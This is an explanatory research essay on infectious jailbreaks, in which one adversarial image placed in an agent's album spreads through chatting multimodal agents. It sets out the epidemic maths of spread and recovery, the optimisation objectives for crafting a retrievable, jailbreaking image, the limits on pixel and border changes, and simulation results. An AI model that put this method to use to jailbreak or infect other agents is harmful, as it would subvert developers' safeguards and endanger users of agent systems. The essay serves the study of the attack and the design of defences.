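# Infectious jailbreaks: how one adversarial image spreads through a population of multimodal agents, and when a cure can clear it

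## The agents, their memories and the chats between them

An infectious jailbreak is an attack on a population of AI agents that exchange messages and pictures. The attacker places an altered picture in the memory of one agent. The picture makes that agent misbehave and send the picture to the agents it talks to, which store it and do the same. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea and the name in *Agent Smith*. They claim that once an attacker has jailbroken a single agent, nearly all the others will become jailbroken at an exponential rate without further action by the attacker. Their evidence is a set of simulations with up to about a million agents, although the largest run began with the picture in the memories of 1,024 agents rather than one.

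A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model past its developers' restrictions, so that it helps with requests it would otherwise refuse. An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered to make a model respond in a way chosen beforehand. The alteration is calculated from the model's internal workings and can be too slight for a person to notice. A multimodal agent is a program built on a model that reads both text and images, with a role to play, a memory and the ability to exchange messages. Gu and colleagues have in mind robots that share what their cameras capture, and assistants that run on phones.

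Without infection, an attacker has to jailbreak agents one at a time. At one agent per round, reaching the whole population takes at least as many rounds as there are agents. The attacker may never get every agent jailbroken at the same time, because early victims recover as newer images push the adversarial one out of their memories.

### One chat, step by step

Each agent in the simulations has a model, a text memory (the chat history), an image memory (the album) and a retrieval module that picks images from the album. Two later papers on defences, *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026), reuse this design, so the attack and the two defences share one test bed.

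The simulation runs in chat rounds. At the start of each round, it randomly splits the agents into two halves, askers and answerers, and pairs each asker with an answerer. Every agent therefore has exactly one chat per round.

Gu and colleagues print the transcript of a harmless chat in which Arvene, a lion whose hobby is music, questions Omarquy, a lazy deer who prefers nature. Arvene's album holds ten pictures, including a hanging terrarium, a claw-foot tub, a garden bench and a grand piano.

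1. Arvene writes a plan. The prompt gives the model Arvene's profile, its chat history and the names of the pictures in its album, and tells the model to select one. The model replies that it would like the hanging terrarium. It has not seen any picture yet.
2. The retrieval module takes the text of the plan and fetches a picture from Arvene's album.
3. Arvene's model looks at the picture and writes a question about it: what is the plant in the hanging planter? Arvene sends the question and the picture to Omarquy.
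4. Omarquy's model reads the question, looks at the picture, and answers that it is a small potted plant with green leaves.
5. Both agents add the question and the answer to their chat histories. Omarquy also adds the picture to its album. Arvene's album stays as it was.

The attack exploits the last step. Suppose the attacker has put a virus image (an adversarial image made to be retrieved, obeyed and passed on) into Arvene's album, and retrieval fetches it instead of the terrarium. Omarquy's model receives the virus image and may misbehave immediately. Either way, Omarquy's album now contains a copy, and Arvene's album still has the original because fetching a picture does not remove it. In a later round, Omarquy may be the asker, paired with Xar, a snooty frog, and the virus image can reach Xar's album the same way without any further action by the attacker.

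The virus image can pass only from the asker to the answerer, because the asker receives nothing but text in return. If Omarquy had been the one with the virus image and Arvene a clean asker, nobody would have opened Omarquy's album during the chat, and Arvene's album would have stayed clean. Gu and colleagues describe one-way transmission as an assumption that makes the attacker's task harder, but it also follows from the storage rule in step 5. (The project page by sail-sg, the account under which the team publishes its code, has the asker storing the image. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own algorithm and the restatement by Ma and colleagues both give the image to the answerer.) Text travels in both directions, and a virus made of text could in principle persist in the chat histories, but the virus studied here is an image stored in the albums.

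### How retrieval picks a picture

The retrieval module has to compare a piece of text with a set of pictures. It does this with CLIP, a published model that has one encoder for text and one for images. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the training of CLIP pushes the arrow of a picture towards the arrow of a text that describes it. Gu and colleagues scale all the arrows to length one. The score of a picture V against a plan P is then

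score(P, V) = E_text(P) · E_image(V),

where E_text and E_image are the two encoders and the dot stands for the inner product, which for arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The module computes the score for every picture in the album and returns the highest.

The module always returns the highest-scoring picture, however small the margin. Suppose the terrarium scores 0.27 against Arvene's plan, a flower pot 0.24 and the piano 0.15 (the figures are invented). The module returns the terrarium. If a picture that scores 0.28 is added, the module returns that one instead, even though the plan names the terrarium. The module uses the model's stated choice only as text to match, and nothing later in the chat checks that it returned the requested picture. An attacker who can make one image score a little higher than ordinary pictures, against nearly any plan an agent is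 likely to write, therefore controls which picture gets sent.

### The population

The agents have different profiles and memories. To make each profile, Gu and colleagues drew a name from a list of real names and the other properties, such as species, personality, hobby, birthday, catchphrase and favourite song, from an open data set of characters in the video game Animal Crossing. They drew each property separately, so a lion can have the catchphrase "ribbette". They filled each agent's album with randomly chosen images.

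Both memories are queues of fixed length. When a queue is full, each new entry pushes out the oldest. By default the chat history holds 3 entries and the album 10, and Wu and colleagues kept both numbers. An agent adds an entry to its history in every round, so a harmful exchange is gone from it after three more rounds. The album changes much more slowly because an agent adds a picture only when it answers, which happens in half of the rounds on average. A new picture therefore stays for ten further answers, or about twenty rounds, and the count restarts if the agent receives the virus image again in that time. In the basic set-up, an agent gets rid of the image only when newer pictures push it out.

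Underneath the profiles, all the agents normally run on the same model. In most of the experiments it is LLaVA-1.5 in its version with 7 billion parameters, an openly available model that takes a picture and a text and returns text. They share the CLIP encoders as well. The simulation also has the model choose the most probable next word every time, so that the same input always gives the same output. Two agents shown the same picture can respond differently only because the text around it differs: another profile, another history, another question. Wu and colleagues, whose agents also query a single model, partly to save computing power, remark that this makes the population more vulnerable. It is easy to see why. The attacker needs an image that works across many texts, which is hard enough, but does not need one that works across many models. (A mixed population of two models is among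 the variants that Gu and colleagues tried.)

The prompts determine how much the texts vary. The plainer of two sets produces short, similar chats, such as Arvene's. The other set instructs the model to act in character and explain its choice of picture. With these prompts, a snooty mouse called Gomes Gomes selects a cushion and adds that it values relaxation after a long day at the centre of attention. This more talkative version is harder to attack, and Gu and colleagues made it their default.

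### Carriers, misbehaving agents and the two infection ratios

A carrier is an agent whose album contains the virus image. A misbehaving agent is one that produces the attacker's chosen harmful output, as a question or as an answer. A carrier may not misbehave, because it may retrieve a different image from its album, or its model may receive the virus image and still write something else. Separate terms are useful because the papers use "infected" for both. Gu and colleagues use it only for carriers that also misbehave, while Wu and colleagues use it for carriers in their equations and for misbehaving agents in their measurements.

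An answerer responds to the picture its partner sends, so its own album does not affect the picture it sees in that round. A carrier that answers a clean asker sees a harmless picture and will normally behave, whereas a clean agent that answers a carrier can misbehave before the virus image has entered its own album. When Gu and colleagues measure how often carrying leads to misbehaviour, they therefore count answerers by whether the partner carried and retrieved the image. Their mathematical model instead gives every carrier the same fixed chance of misbehaving in each round. Because the pairing is random, the share of answerers who face a carrier is on average the same as the share of carriers in the population, so this simplification has little effect on the totals, though it would be wrong about any particular agent.

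Gu and colleagues defined misbehaviour using AdvBench, a set of 574 harmful strings used to test jailbreaks. They first gave all the strings directly to LLaVA-1.5, and in 28 cases the smaller model broke its own restrictions without any attack. They removed those strings and chose their targets from the rest, which makes it less likely that a later success came from a model that would have produced the string anyway. For simplicity, they used the same string as both the harmful question and the harmful answer.

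Two ratios track the attack. The current infection ratio is the share of all agents that produce the harmful string in a given round. The cumulative infection ratio is the share that have produced it at least once since the start. In one of the runs with 256 agents and the plainer prompts, 59 agents had produced the string by round 8, a cumulative ratio of 23.05%, and 36 produced it in that round, a current ratio of 14.06%. The cumulative ratio can never fall, so it measures how far the harm reached, but detecting recovery requires the current ratio.

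An agent counts as misbehaving only if its output matches the harmful string exactly. One that repeats the string word for word and then adds an unrelated remark is counted as well behaved, so the figures err on the low side. Neither ratio counts carriers, so many albums may still hold the virus image even when no agent misbehaves.

### What the attacker has at the start

Wu and colleagues describe the attacker's position most fully. The attacker has white-box access to one agent, which means knowing the details of its model, including its internal parameters, and the parameters of its retrieval encoder. The attacker can also write to that agent's memory. They call this agent "Patient Zero" and imagine the attacker bringing it into an open system. Ma and colleagues also assume full access to one agent, its album and its chat history, with no power to intervene in any other agent. Gu and colleagues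 do not list these conditions in one place, but their method depends on them because they craft the image by calculating how changes to its pixels shift the outputs of LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP.

The attacker has access to only one agent, but if all agents share a model and an encoder, knowing one agent's parameters means knowing them all. The attacker does not know the other agents' profiles, albums and histories, and cannot influence which agents chat with each other. To substitute for the missing texts, Gu and colleagues ran 64 agents for 32 rounds without an attack and recorded 1,024 chats. They used 512 of these to craft the image and the rest to check it, then attacked a population whose profiles had not been used in the crafting. The attacker therefore also needs a fair idea of how such agents talk, including the wording of their prompts. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of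 chat records could be hard to obtain in practice.

Ma and colleagues call this level of access readily achievable in real deployments. That seems fair for a population built on LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP, since anyone can download both. The claim is much less obvious for agents that run on a model whose owner keeps the parameters secret, because the attacker would have to compute the image on another model and hope it still worked.

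## The mathematics of the spread and the threshold for recovery

Although the simulated agents are complicated, one equation can describe how the image spreads through them. Gu and colleagues build it from three probabilities. In any round, a carrier misbehaves with probability α, infects a clean answerer it questions with probability β, and loses the image with probability γ. An answerer stores whatever picture it receives, so in these chats β is essentially the chance that the asker's retrieval module picks the virus image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that all three probabilities may change from round to round, but treat them as constants representing averages. Much of what follows depends on whether it is reasonable to treat γ as constant.

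### One round of the spread

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are carriers, so the share of carriers, c, is 0.1, and that β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The agents form 500 pairs. In each pair, the asker is a carrier with probability c and the answerer is clean with probability 1 − c, so both are true with probability c(1 − c) = 0.09, or in 45 pairs on average. Only these pairs can produce new carriers, because a clean asker has no virus image to send and an answerer that already has the image cannot become a carrier again. The image spreads in 80% of the 45 pairs, creating 36 new carriers, while 10 of the 100 old carriers lose it. The next round therefore begins with 126 carriers.

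In general,

next c = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2.

The first term counts the carriers that keep the image, and the second counts the new carriers. The factor of one half appears because N agents form only N/2 pairs, and each pair can add at most one carrier.

The equation does not include α, the probability that a carrier misbehaves, because in this model carriers pass the image on equally readily whether or not they misbehave. The share of agents that misbehave is αc, so a defence that lowered only α would reduce the visible harm without slowing the spread.

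The figure of 36 new carriers is an average. Gu and colleagues treat the actual number as a binomial variable, the count of successes in N/2 independent trials, and then replace it with its average, reasoning that the scatter becomes negligible when N is large. This is reasonable for most of the run. Even at its largest, the standard deviation of the newly infected share in one round is about 2 percentage points for 256 agents and 0.03 percentage points for a million. But the average describes the first few rounds poorly. A single carrier infects half an agent per round on average, but in any given round it infects either one agent or none, depending on whether it asks or answers, so the start of the spread depends on chance.

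### The curve, the plateau and the threshold

To get a formula for c at any time, Gu and colleagues turn the round-by-round rule into a differential equation, in which time flows continuously:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and c grows at a rate of β/2 − γ times its own size, which is exponential growth. Later, more and more of the carriers' questions go to agents that already have the image, and the growth slows. If β is greater than 2γ, the solution is

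c(t) = c₀(β − 2γ) / [(β − 2γ − c₀β)·e^(−(β−2γ)t/2) + c₀β],

where c₀ is the share of carriers at the start. As t grows, the exponential term vanishes and c₀ cancels, which leaves a plateau of 1 − 2γ/β. There is a quicker way to find it: at the plateau, gains equal losses, so β(1 − c)/2 = γ.

In the example that Gu and colleagues plot, α is 0.95, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. The share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, and the share of misbehaving agents at 0.95 × 75% = 71.25%. These values don't depend on the starting share, so if more than 75% of the agents carry the image at the start, the share of carriers falls to 75%. Gu and colleagues found that the curves fit simulations of 16,384 agents well. They set the three probabilities themselves there, so the fit supports the algebra and the use of averages, but it cannot show that the probabilities are constant for agents with real albums.

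The plateau is above zero only if β exceeds 2γ. The recovery threshold is therefore β ≤ 2γ, and when it is met, the share of carriers falls to zero from any starting point. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, asks the questions in half of those rounds, and infects its partner with probability β each time it asks. In a population that is still almost entirely clean, one carrier therefore infects β/(2γ) others on average before it recovers. When β ≤ 2γ, this number is at most 1, so new infections cannot keep up with recoveries.

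Epidemiologists call this number R₀, the basic reproduction number, and the model is their standard susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. It describes diseases that leave no immunity behind, just as an agent that has lost the image can catch it again in the next round. The survey *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021), which gives gonorrhoea as an example of such a disease, states the general theorem that, with infection rate λ and recovery rate μ, the infection either dies out or settles at a share of 1 − μ/λ. Setting λ = β/2 and μ = γ gives the plateau above. *Epidemic Size in the SIS Model of Endemic Infections* (2007) has the same plateau and the same threshold at R₀ = 1, and presents the rate equation as a large-population approximation to a random process. The threshold was already well understood, but Gu and colleagues make the new claim that chatting agents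 obey it, with retrieval acting as contagion and forgetting as recovery.

### Why a much larger population takes only a little longer

While carriers are rare, every round multiplies their number by about the same factor. A population a thousand times as large therefore needs only as many extra rounds as it takes to multiply by a thousand. For a single seed agent, c₀ = 1/N, and Gu and colleagues solve their equation for the number of rounds T until the share of carriers reaches a target c_T:

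T = 2/(β − 2γ) · [ln N + ln( c_T(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − c_Tβ) )].

Only the first term in the brackets depends on N, and it is a logarithm.

Their illustration uses the fastest possible spread, with β = 1 and γ = 0. Infecting a billion agents then takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, which is correct for the differential equation, since 2 × ln 1,000 = 13.8. But the chats happen in discrete rounds, and with these values the round-by-round rule multiplies a small number of carriers by 1.5 each time. Multiplying by a thousand therefore takes about 17 rounds (ln 1,000 / ln 1.5).

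The image spreads faster in the differential equation because growth there compounds continuously. An agent that has just caught the image starts passing it on at once, which gives a growth factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, per round. A real answerer can't pass it on until the next round, when it can ask a question. Starting from one carrier in a million, the differential equation passes 90% after 32 rounds and the round-by-round rule after 38. The scaling is logarithmic in both versions, and the plateau and threshold are also the same because gains and losses balance at the same share.

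The population size N enters the formula for T only because c₀ = 1/N, and it does not appear in the equation itself. A million agents with 1,024 seed agents should therefore follow the same curve as about a thousand agents with one, skipping roughly the first 17 rounds that a million agents with a single seed would need. The largest simulation began with this head start, which matters when interpreting its results.

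### What a real album does to γ

The simulated agents have no fixed chance γ of losing the image, because they lose it only when newer pictures push it out of their albums. Gu and colleagues point out that a longer album means a lower γ, but they don't analyze the relation further. The calculation below is not theirs, but it is based on their storage rule and random pairing.

Suppose an agent's album holds B pictures and the agent, until now clean, has just received the virus image. The image stays in the album for B more answers. The agent asks as often as it answers, so it asks about B questions before the image drops out. Each question infects a clean partner with probability β. One carrier in a clean population therefore infects about βB others, and the infection grows only if βB is greater than 1.

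With B = 1, the number of carriers has no tendency to grow. Even if β = 1, a carrier infects one other agent on average and then loses its own copy of the image, so the number of carriers rises and falls only by chance.

B further answers take 2B rounds on average, which corresponds to a constant γ = 1/(2B). With this value, the condition β > 2γ becomes β > 1/B, or βB > 1. Both versions therefore give the same condition for whether the image can spread.

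A constant γ and an album behave differently once the image has spread. With a constant γ, a carrier that receives the image again still has a chance γ of recovering in the next round. In an album, the second copy restarts the count toward the image's removal. When most agents are carriers, new copies arrive so often that hardly any of them get rid of the image.

The plateau under the album rule is easy to find. An agent is clean only if none of the last B pictures it received was the virus image. Each picture comes from a random partner, which is a carrier with probability c and retrieves the virus image with probability β. The chance that one picture is harmless is therefore 1 − βc, and the chance that all B are harmless is (1 − βc)^B. Hence

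c = 1 − (1 − βc)^B.

*A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2005) derives the same equation for people who remember their last T contacts and stay infected as long as that memory includes at least one exposure. If p is the chance that contact with an infected person leads to an exposure, the threshold is p = 1/T. Replacing p with β and T with B gives the threshold for albums, β = 1/B.

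For B = 2 and β = 1, the equation becomes c = 2c − c², whose only solutions are 0 and 1. Once the image takes hold, every agent becomes a carrier. The constant-γ model, with γ = 1/4, puts the plateau at 50%. The gap is large for other values as well:

| Album length B | β | Plateau with constant γ = 1/(2B) | Plateau under the album rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 94% |
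| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Simulations by Gu and colleagues give some evidence about which column is more accurate. With two-image albums, the current infection ratio still passed 90%, far above the 50% that a constant γ of 1/4 would allow.

The album rule also affects how fast the image spreads. No copy can drop out of a ten-image album in its first nine rounds, and by then it has produced many more. Early growth with β = 1 is therefore almost exactly the full factor of 1.5 per round, as if γ were zero. With two-image albums, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 1.31. This slower growth should delay the spread among 256 agents by about seven rounds, and the delay in the simulations was five or six.

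The original equation can still hold if γ falls as the number of carriers rises. Gu and colleagues allow for this by calling their constants averages. But the value of γ then depends heavily on when it is measured. With B = 2 and β = 0.8, a carrier surrounded by clean agents loses the image with an average chance of 0.25 per round. At the plateau, that chance is only 0.025, because most agents receive a new copy before the old one has gone. The threshold should be calculated with the value from the early phase. A defender who measured γ in a saturated population and compared it with β would conclude that the album contributes almost nothing to recovery.

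### What the threshold can test

Gu and colleagues present the condition as a guideline for provable defences, because a defence that lowers β to 2γ or below will clear the infection. They say that how to design a practical defence remains an open question.

This target is hard to meet. With the default album of ten pictures, β has to fall to 0.1. If the virus image would otherwise always get through, a filter that stops 80% of its transmissions leaves β at 0.2, and by the album calculation 84% of the agents still end up as carriers. The filter has to stop 90% of transmissions before the image dies out. Shortening the albums instead would leave agents with hardly any visual memory, because if β stays at 1, only an album that holds a single picture meets the condition. The remaining option is to remove the image actively. With β = 1 in the basic model, every carrier would need at least a 50%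 chance of losing the image in each round.

Wu and colleagues start from the same equation and aim to both lower β and raise γ. Their cure is a second image that competes with the virus image for the same albums, so β ≤ 2γ alone no longer determines the outcome. They derive a separate condition, ε > η, for a cure that converts carriers faster than the virus image converts them back.

A defence that only just meets the threshold is of little practical use because the infection fades so slowly. Suppose β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, which is exactly at the threshold, and half of the population is infected. By the equation, 8% are still carriers after 100 rounds, and 1% after 1,000. Raising γ to 0.15 reduces the share after 100 rounds to about 0.2%. Meeting the condition also doesn't prevent all harm. If each carrier infects 0.9 others on average, the infection eventually dies out, but each seed agent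 leads to an average of ten carriers in total, including itself.

The proof also assumes a very large population, in which chance averages out. In a smaller one, the infection can die out early by luck, which helps the defender. As *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out, R₀ > 1 guarantees an outbreak only in models without randomness. In random models, it makes an outbreak possible. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, an infection that starts from a single carrier dies out by chance one time in six. Albums change these odds. With β = 1, the chance of dying out is 38% if albums hold two pictures and about one in a thousand if they hold ten. An attacker can make early extinction very unlikely by planting several copies.

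Once the image is well established, the infection will eventually die out by chance, but no simulation will run long enough to show it. For the SIS model above its threshold, *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024) cites a known result that the average duration of an outbreak grows exponentially with the population size, N. The leading term is e^(kN), with k = ln R₀ − 1 + 1/R₀. For 256 agents and R₀ = 4, the value in the plateau example, this comes to about e^163 units of time.

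The proof depends on random mixing. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* explains that, under this assumption, the risk to a clean individual depends only on the overall share infected, not on who meets whom. Agents in real use would presumably talk mostly to a few regular partners. Suppose that a tenth of them chat only among themselves with β = 0.8, that the rest have β = 0.1, and that γ is 0.1 for all. The average β is 0.17, which is below 2γ = 0.2, so the population as a whole appears to meet the condition for recovery. The image dies out in the larger group, but in the smaller one it settles at 75% infected and can spread again whenever an outside agent joins a chat. A defender would have to check the condition for each group that keeps to itself.

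The model also assumes that β does not depend on how far the image has spread, but Wu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their account, harmful text in an agent's chat history makes the agent more likely to retrieve the virus image, and retrieving it adds more harmful text to the history. If so, β is higher in a heavily infected population than in a nearly clean one. As an invented example, suppose that albums hold ten images and that β is 0.08 while carriers are rare and 0.5 once harmful chats are common. An image placed in one album then dies out, since βB is 0.8, but the same image placed in most of the albums at once stays in nearly all of them. Dodds and Watts found this pattern in contagions that need more than one exposure to take hold, and called it critical mass. A defender who tested such a population with a single seed agent would see the infection disappear and might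 wrongly conclude that the defence could also clear a large infection.

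## How one image gets retrieved, obeyed and passed on

The equation for the spread takes α and β as given, but both depend on how well the attacker has made the virus image. Gu and colleagues start from an ideal image, which would meet three conditions for every possible pair of agents:

1. If the asker's album contains the image, the retrieval module returns it, whatever the plan says.
2. When the asker's model sees the image, it writes the harmful question, whatever its chat history contains.
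3. When the answerer's model sees the image together with the harmful question, it writes the harmful answer, again whatever its chat history contains.

The first condition alone makes β equal to 1, because the answerer stores any image it receives. α equals 1 only if all three conditions hold. The second and third describe what a model writes when given the image, which happens only if the retrieval module picks that image.

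No real image meets these conditions perfectly, so Gu and colleagues measure how close an image comes. β is the share of askers carrying the image whose retrieval module picks it. α is β multiplied by how often a model that sees the image writes the exact target string. If retrieval succeeds 90% of the time and the model then writes the string 80% of the time, β is 0.9 and α is 0.72.

Measured this way, α can't be larger than β. The basic model treats the two as independent, and the example Gu and colleagues plot (α = 0.95, β = 0.8) breaks this limit. With α capped at 0.8, if 75% of the agents were carriers, at most 60% would misbehave, rather than 71.25%. The limit doesn't affect the algebra, but it means a defence that disrupts retrieval reduces both the number of carriers and how often each one misbehaves.

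### Fitting the image

To be chosen, the image has to score highly with the CLIP encoders. Writing "choose me" on it wouldn't work, because the asker's model generates its plan from the images' names, before it processes any of them.

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a score, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that improves it. The attacker repeats both steps thousands of times. The score is a weighted sum of three objectives, each averaged over the 512 chats recorded from a clean population.

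One objective is the match with retrieval queries. For M recorded plans, P₁ to P_M, it is the average score of the virus image V:

(1/M) · Σ E_text(P_m) · E_image(V).

The other two objectives measure how likely the model is to write the target string, first as a question and then as an answer. A language model writes in small pieces (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the target string consists of the pieces y₁ to y_L, the objective for the question is

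(1/(M·L)) · Σ_m Σ_l log p(y_l | asker's text in chat m, y₁ … y_(l−1), V).

The asker's text includes its profile and chat history. The value is highest when the model is nearly certain of every piece of the target. The simulated agents always choose the most probable next piece, so an exact match requires only that each piece of the target be the most probable when its turn comes, even if the model isn't nearly certain of it. The last piece is the marker that ends a reply, so the model also has to stop in the right place.

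The objective for the answer has the same form, with the answerer's text in place of the asker's. It differs slightly from the third condition, because agents in a clean population ask only harmless questions. Gu and colleagues therefore fit the image to produce the harmful answer after any question, and they found that it still worked when the question was harmful. Fitting the image this way helps the attacker, because the answerer may still misbehave if the asker sends the virus image with an ordinary question.

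All three objectives compete for the same pixels. Gu and colleagues found that the weight given to retrieval hardly affected the results unless it was too large. Wu and colleagues argue that a virus image, which a model must obey as well as retrieve, is always harder to find than an image that only has to be retrieved, and their cure image relies on this difference.

### Why the image works on unfamiliar agents

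For the retrieval objective, there is a simple geometric reason why averaging makes the image work with new plans. The average of the M scores equals the score of the image against the average of the M plan embeddings:

(1/M) · Σ E_text(P_m) · E_image(V) = P̄ · E_image(V), where P̄ = (1/M) · Σ E_text(P_m).

Fitting the image to 512 plans therefore means moving its embedding towards the centre of the plans' embeddings. The details of any one recorded plan have little effect on the centre's position. A new plan probably lies around the same centre, as long as similar agents wrote it with similar prompts.

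Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested this idea without trying to make a model misbehave. They altered a picture so that its embedding moved towards the centre of the embeddings of 100 captions. They then added it to a collection of 5,000 pictures and searched the collection with 25,000 captions, each describing one of those pictures. The altered picture was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, or about 85%, compared with 102 for the most successful ordinary picture.

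They explain the result with similarity scores from ImageBind, an encoder that, like CLIP, places text and pictures in a shared space. A picture and its correct caption had an average similarity of only 0.311, because texts and pictures tend to form separate clusters. The centre of the captions had an average similarity of 0.454 with the individual captions. The altered picture came close enough to that centre to have an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the caption's own picture was.

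The 85% figure is not an estimate of β for the chatting agents. The virus image has to outrank only nine other images in a full album, instead of 5,000, and plans written from a common template are probably more alike than captions of photographs. But the virus image must also make a model write something, which Zhang and colleagues did not need their picture to do.

Averaging also helps with the two text objectives, although they don't reduce to a single centre. A pixel change that works with most agents' profiles improves the total much more than one that works with a single profile, which improves only one record out of 512 and may make others worse. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) uses the same principle. It describes how to build one alteration from many images so that an image classifier mislabels most other images as well. Gu and colleagues instead need one picture that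 works with many texts.

Averaging over 512 records doesn't guarantee that the image will work on others. An image 336 pixels on each side has over 300,000 adjustable colour values, enough to fit peculiarities of those 512 records. Gu and colleagues therefore tested the image at intervals on the other 512 records and used the results to choose a version. Longer fitting did not always help. In one preliminary test, the version taken after 50 passes through the records led 85% of the agents to misbehave at least once by round 16, compared with only 66% for the version taken after 100 passes. In the simulations, the number of records also mattered.

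### The worst match

The objective favors a high average score across plans, but the module retrieves a virus image for a given plan only if it outscores the other pictures in the album on that plan. Suppose that the best ordinary picture always scores 0.30 (all figures here are invented). A virus image that scores 0.45 against three plans and 0.25 against a fourth averages 0.40, but the module retrieves it for only three of the four. An image that scores 0.33 against all four has a lower average, but the module retrieves it every time.

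For this reason, Gu and colleagues call the lowest score across the plans the bottleneck. They considered versions of the image that produced the target string often enough on the held-out records (they give 98% as an example) and chose the one with the highest bottleneck score. If this score is higher than any ordinary picture's, retrieval never fails and β is 1.

The lowest score can understate how reliably the virus image is retrieved, however. β depends on the share of plans for which the image comes first, and one very bad match among 512 plans reduces that share by only about 0.2%. Even frequent failures mostly slow the spread rather than prevent it. With β = 0.75, the number of carriers initially grows by a factor of about 1.375 per round, compared with 1.5 at β = 1, so a thousandfold increase takes about 22 rounds instead of 17.

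The failures may also cluster in particular agents. An agent's profile never changes, so an agent that writes plans in an unusual way might repeatedly fail to retrieve the image. It would rarely pass the image on, but it could still misbehave when it answered a carrier.

### Changes to every pixel and changes to the border

The attack would be easiest if the attacker could change the image without limit, but the result might look like coloured noise. Gu and colleagues therefore limit the changes in one of two ways.

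A pixel attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may move by at most 8 steps in one version and 16 in another, about 3% and 6% of the range. The picture still shows the same thing, and a person may notice nothing or see a faint grain. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people may dismiss this grain as an imaging artefact, but also reports that such changes can affect human perception.

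A border attack changes only a thin strip around the edge of the image, but the pixels in that strip can take any colour. The main tests use strips 6 or 8 pixels wide, which cover about 7% and 9% of the image.

The border attack goes back to Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*. They imagined somebody trying to get a forbidden video past a website's filter without spoiling it for viewers. When they put the same 4-pixel frame around every photograph in a standard test, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 0.1%. A black frame of the same width only lowered it to 72%, so the damage came from the calculated colours, not the frame itself. Their main method added the frame outside the photograph, but replacing the outermost pixels, as Gu and colleagues do, worked almost as well.

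Gu and colleagues say both limits keep the changes imperceptible to people. This is plausible for the pixel attack but doubtful for the border attack, because a strip of arbitrary colours is visible to anyone who looks at the edge. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) classes such frames as conspicuous changes that people can usually ignore. *Sparse-RS* (2020) points out that a frame also leaves the subject of the picture uncovered. A person might therefore take it for decoration or a damaged edge.

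Nobody looks at the images in the simulations, so the visibility of the changes made to an image would matter only in a system where people check what the agents store or send. Limits on those changes do affect how well the attack works, because tighter limits leave less room to satisfy all three objectives.

### Contagion without harm

Wu and colleagues distinguish a virus image's contagiousness, its ability to spread from agent to agent, from its pathogenicity, its ability to make an agent produce malicious output. Contagiousness comes from the retrieval objective, and pathogenicity from the two text objectives. An image fitted only to the text objectives would be an ordinary jailbreak. It could make an agent misbehave if the retrieval module picked it, but it would not be optimized to get picked. With only the retrieval objective, an image would spread through the albums while the agents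 kept chatting normally about whatever it showed.

Retrieval and storage don't depend on what the models write about the image, so a model that resists it completely still passes it on.

Gu and colleagues examined three attacks that failed when the limits were too tight, with borders only 4 pixels wide and the more talkative prompts. The infection ratio rose very slowly in one, rose and then suddenly dropped in another, and stayed low throughout in the third. In all three, β remained high, so the image was spreading rapidly through the albums, but α had fallen. Judging by the infection ratios alone, the agents would have seemed to be resisting the image or recovering from it.

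They suggest that the sudden drops occurred because the agents' chats gradually came to differ from those used to fit the image. This seems likely, since those earlier chats came from a clean population and contained none of the harmful text that fills the histories once an attack is under way. The image's match with the plans evidently held up better than its control over the exact wording.

But these carriers were not behaving normally. Many wrote something close to the target, with a few words replaced or an irrelevant remark at the end, and the exact-match rule counted these outputs as harmless. So Gu and colleagues also scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. In round 31, the average scores against the target were 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63 in the three cases. When they counted every output that scored above 0.5 as harmful, they concluded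 that their main results understate the attack. The failures therefore show that an image can keep spreading after it has lost precise control of what the agents write, but not that it can spread harmlessly. The cure image of Wu and colleagues is better evidence for harmless spreading, because it travels by the same route and the agents that receive it give ordinary answers.

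## Simulations of the attack, from 256 agents to one million

Gu and colleagues ran most of their tests on 256 agents. They put the virus image into one agent's album, let the population chat, and counted how many agents wrote the harmful target string exactly. Most of the ratios they report are averages over five such strings.

### One seed among 256 agents

With the plainer prompts, 23% of the agents had misbehaved at least once by round 8 and 94% by round 16. By round 24 the figure was 99.6%, which is every agent but one. The talkative prompts slowed the attack a little without changing where it ended:

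| Prompts | Change to the image | Cumulative ratio at rounds 8, 16, 24 | Current ratio at rounds 8, 16, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Border, 6 pixels wide | 23.1%, 93.8%, 99.6% | 14.1%, 90.6%, 99.1% |
| Talkative | Border, 6 pixels wide | 16.7%, 89.0%, 99.5% | 9.5%, 81.5%, 98.1% |
| Talkative | Border, 8 pixels wide | 20.9%, 92.0%, 99.6% | 12.0%, 86.6%, 98.4% |
| Talkative | Every pixel, by up to 8 steps | 17.1%, 89.3%, 99.5% | 10.2%, 82.2%, 98.0% |
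| Talkative | Every pixel, by up to 16 steps | 17.7%, 88.2%, 99.5% | 10.5%, 82.4%, 98.8% |

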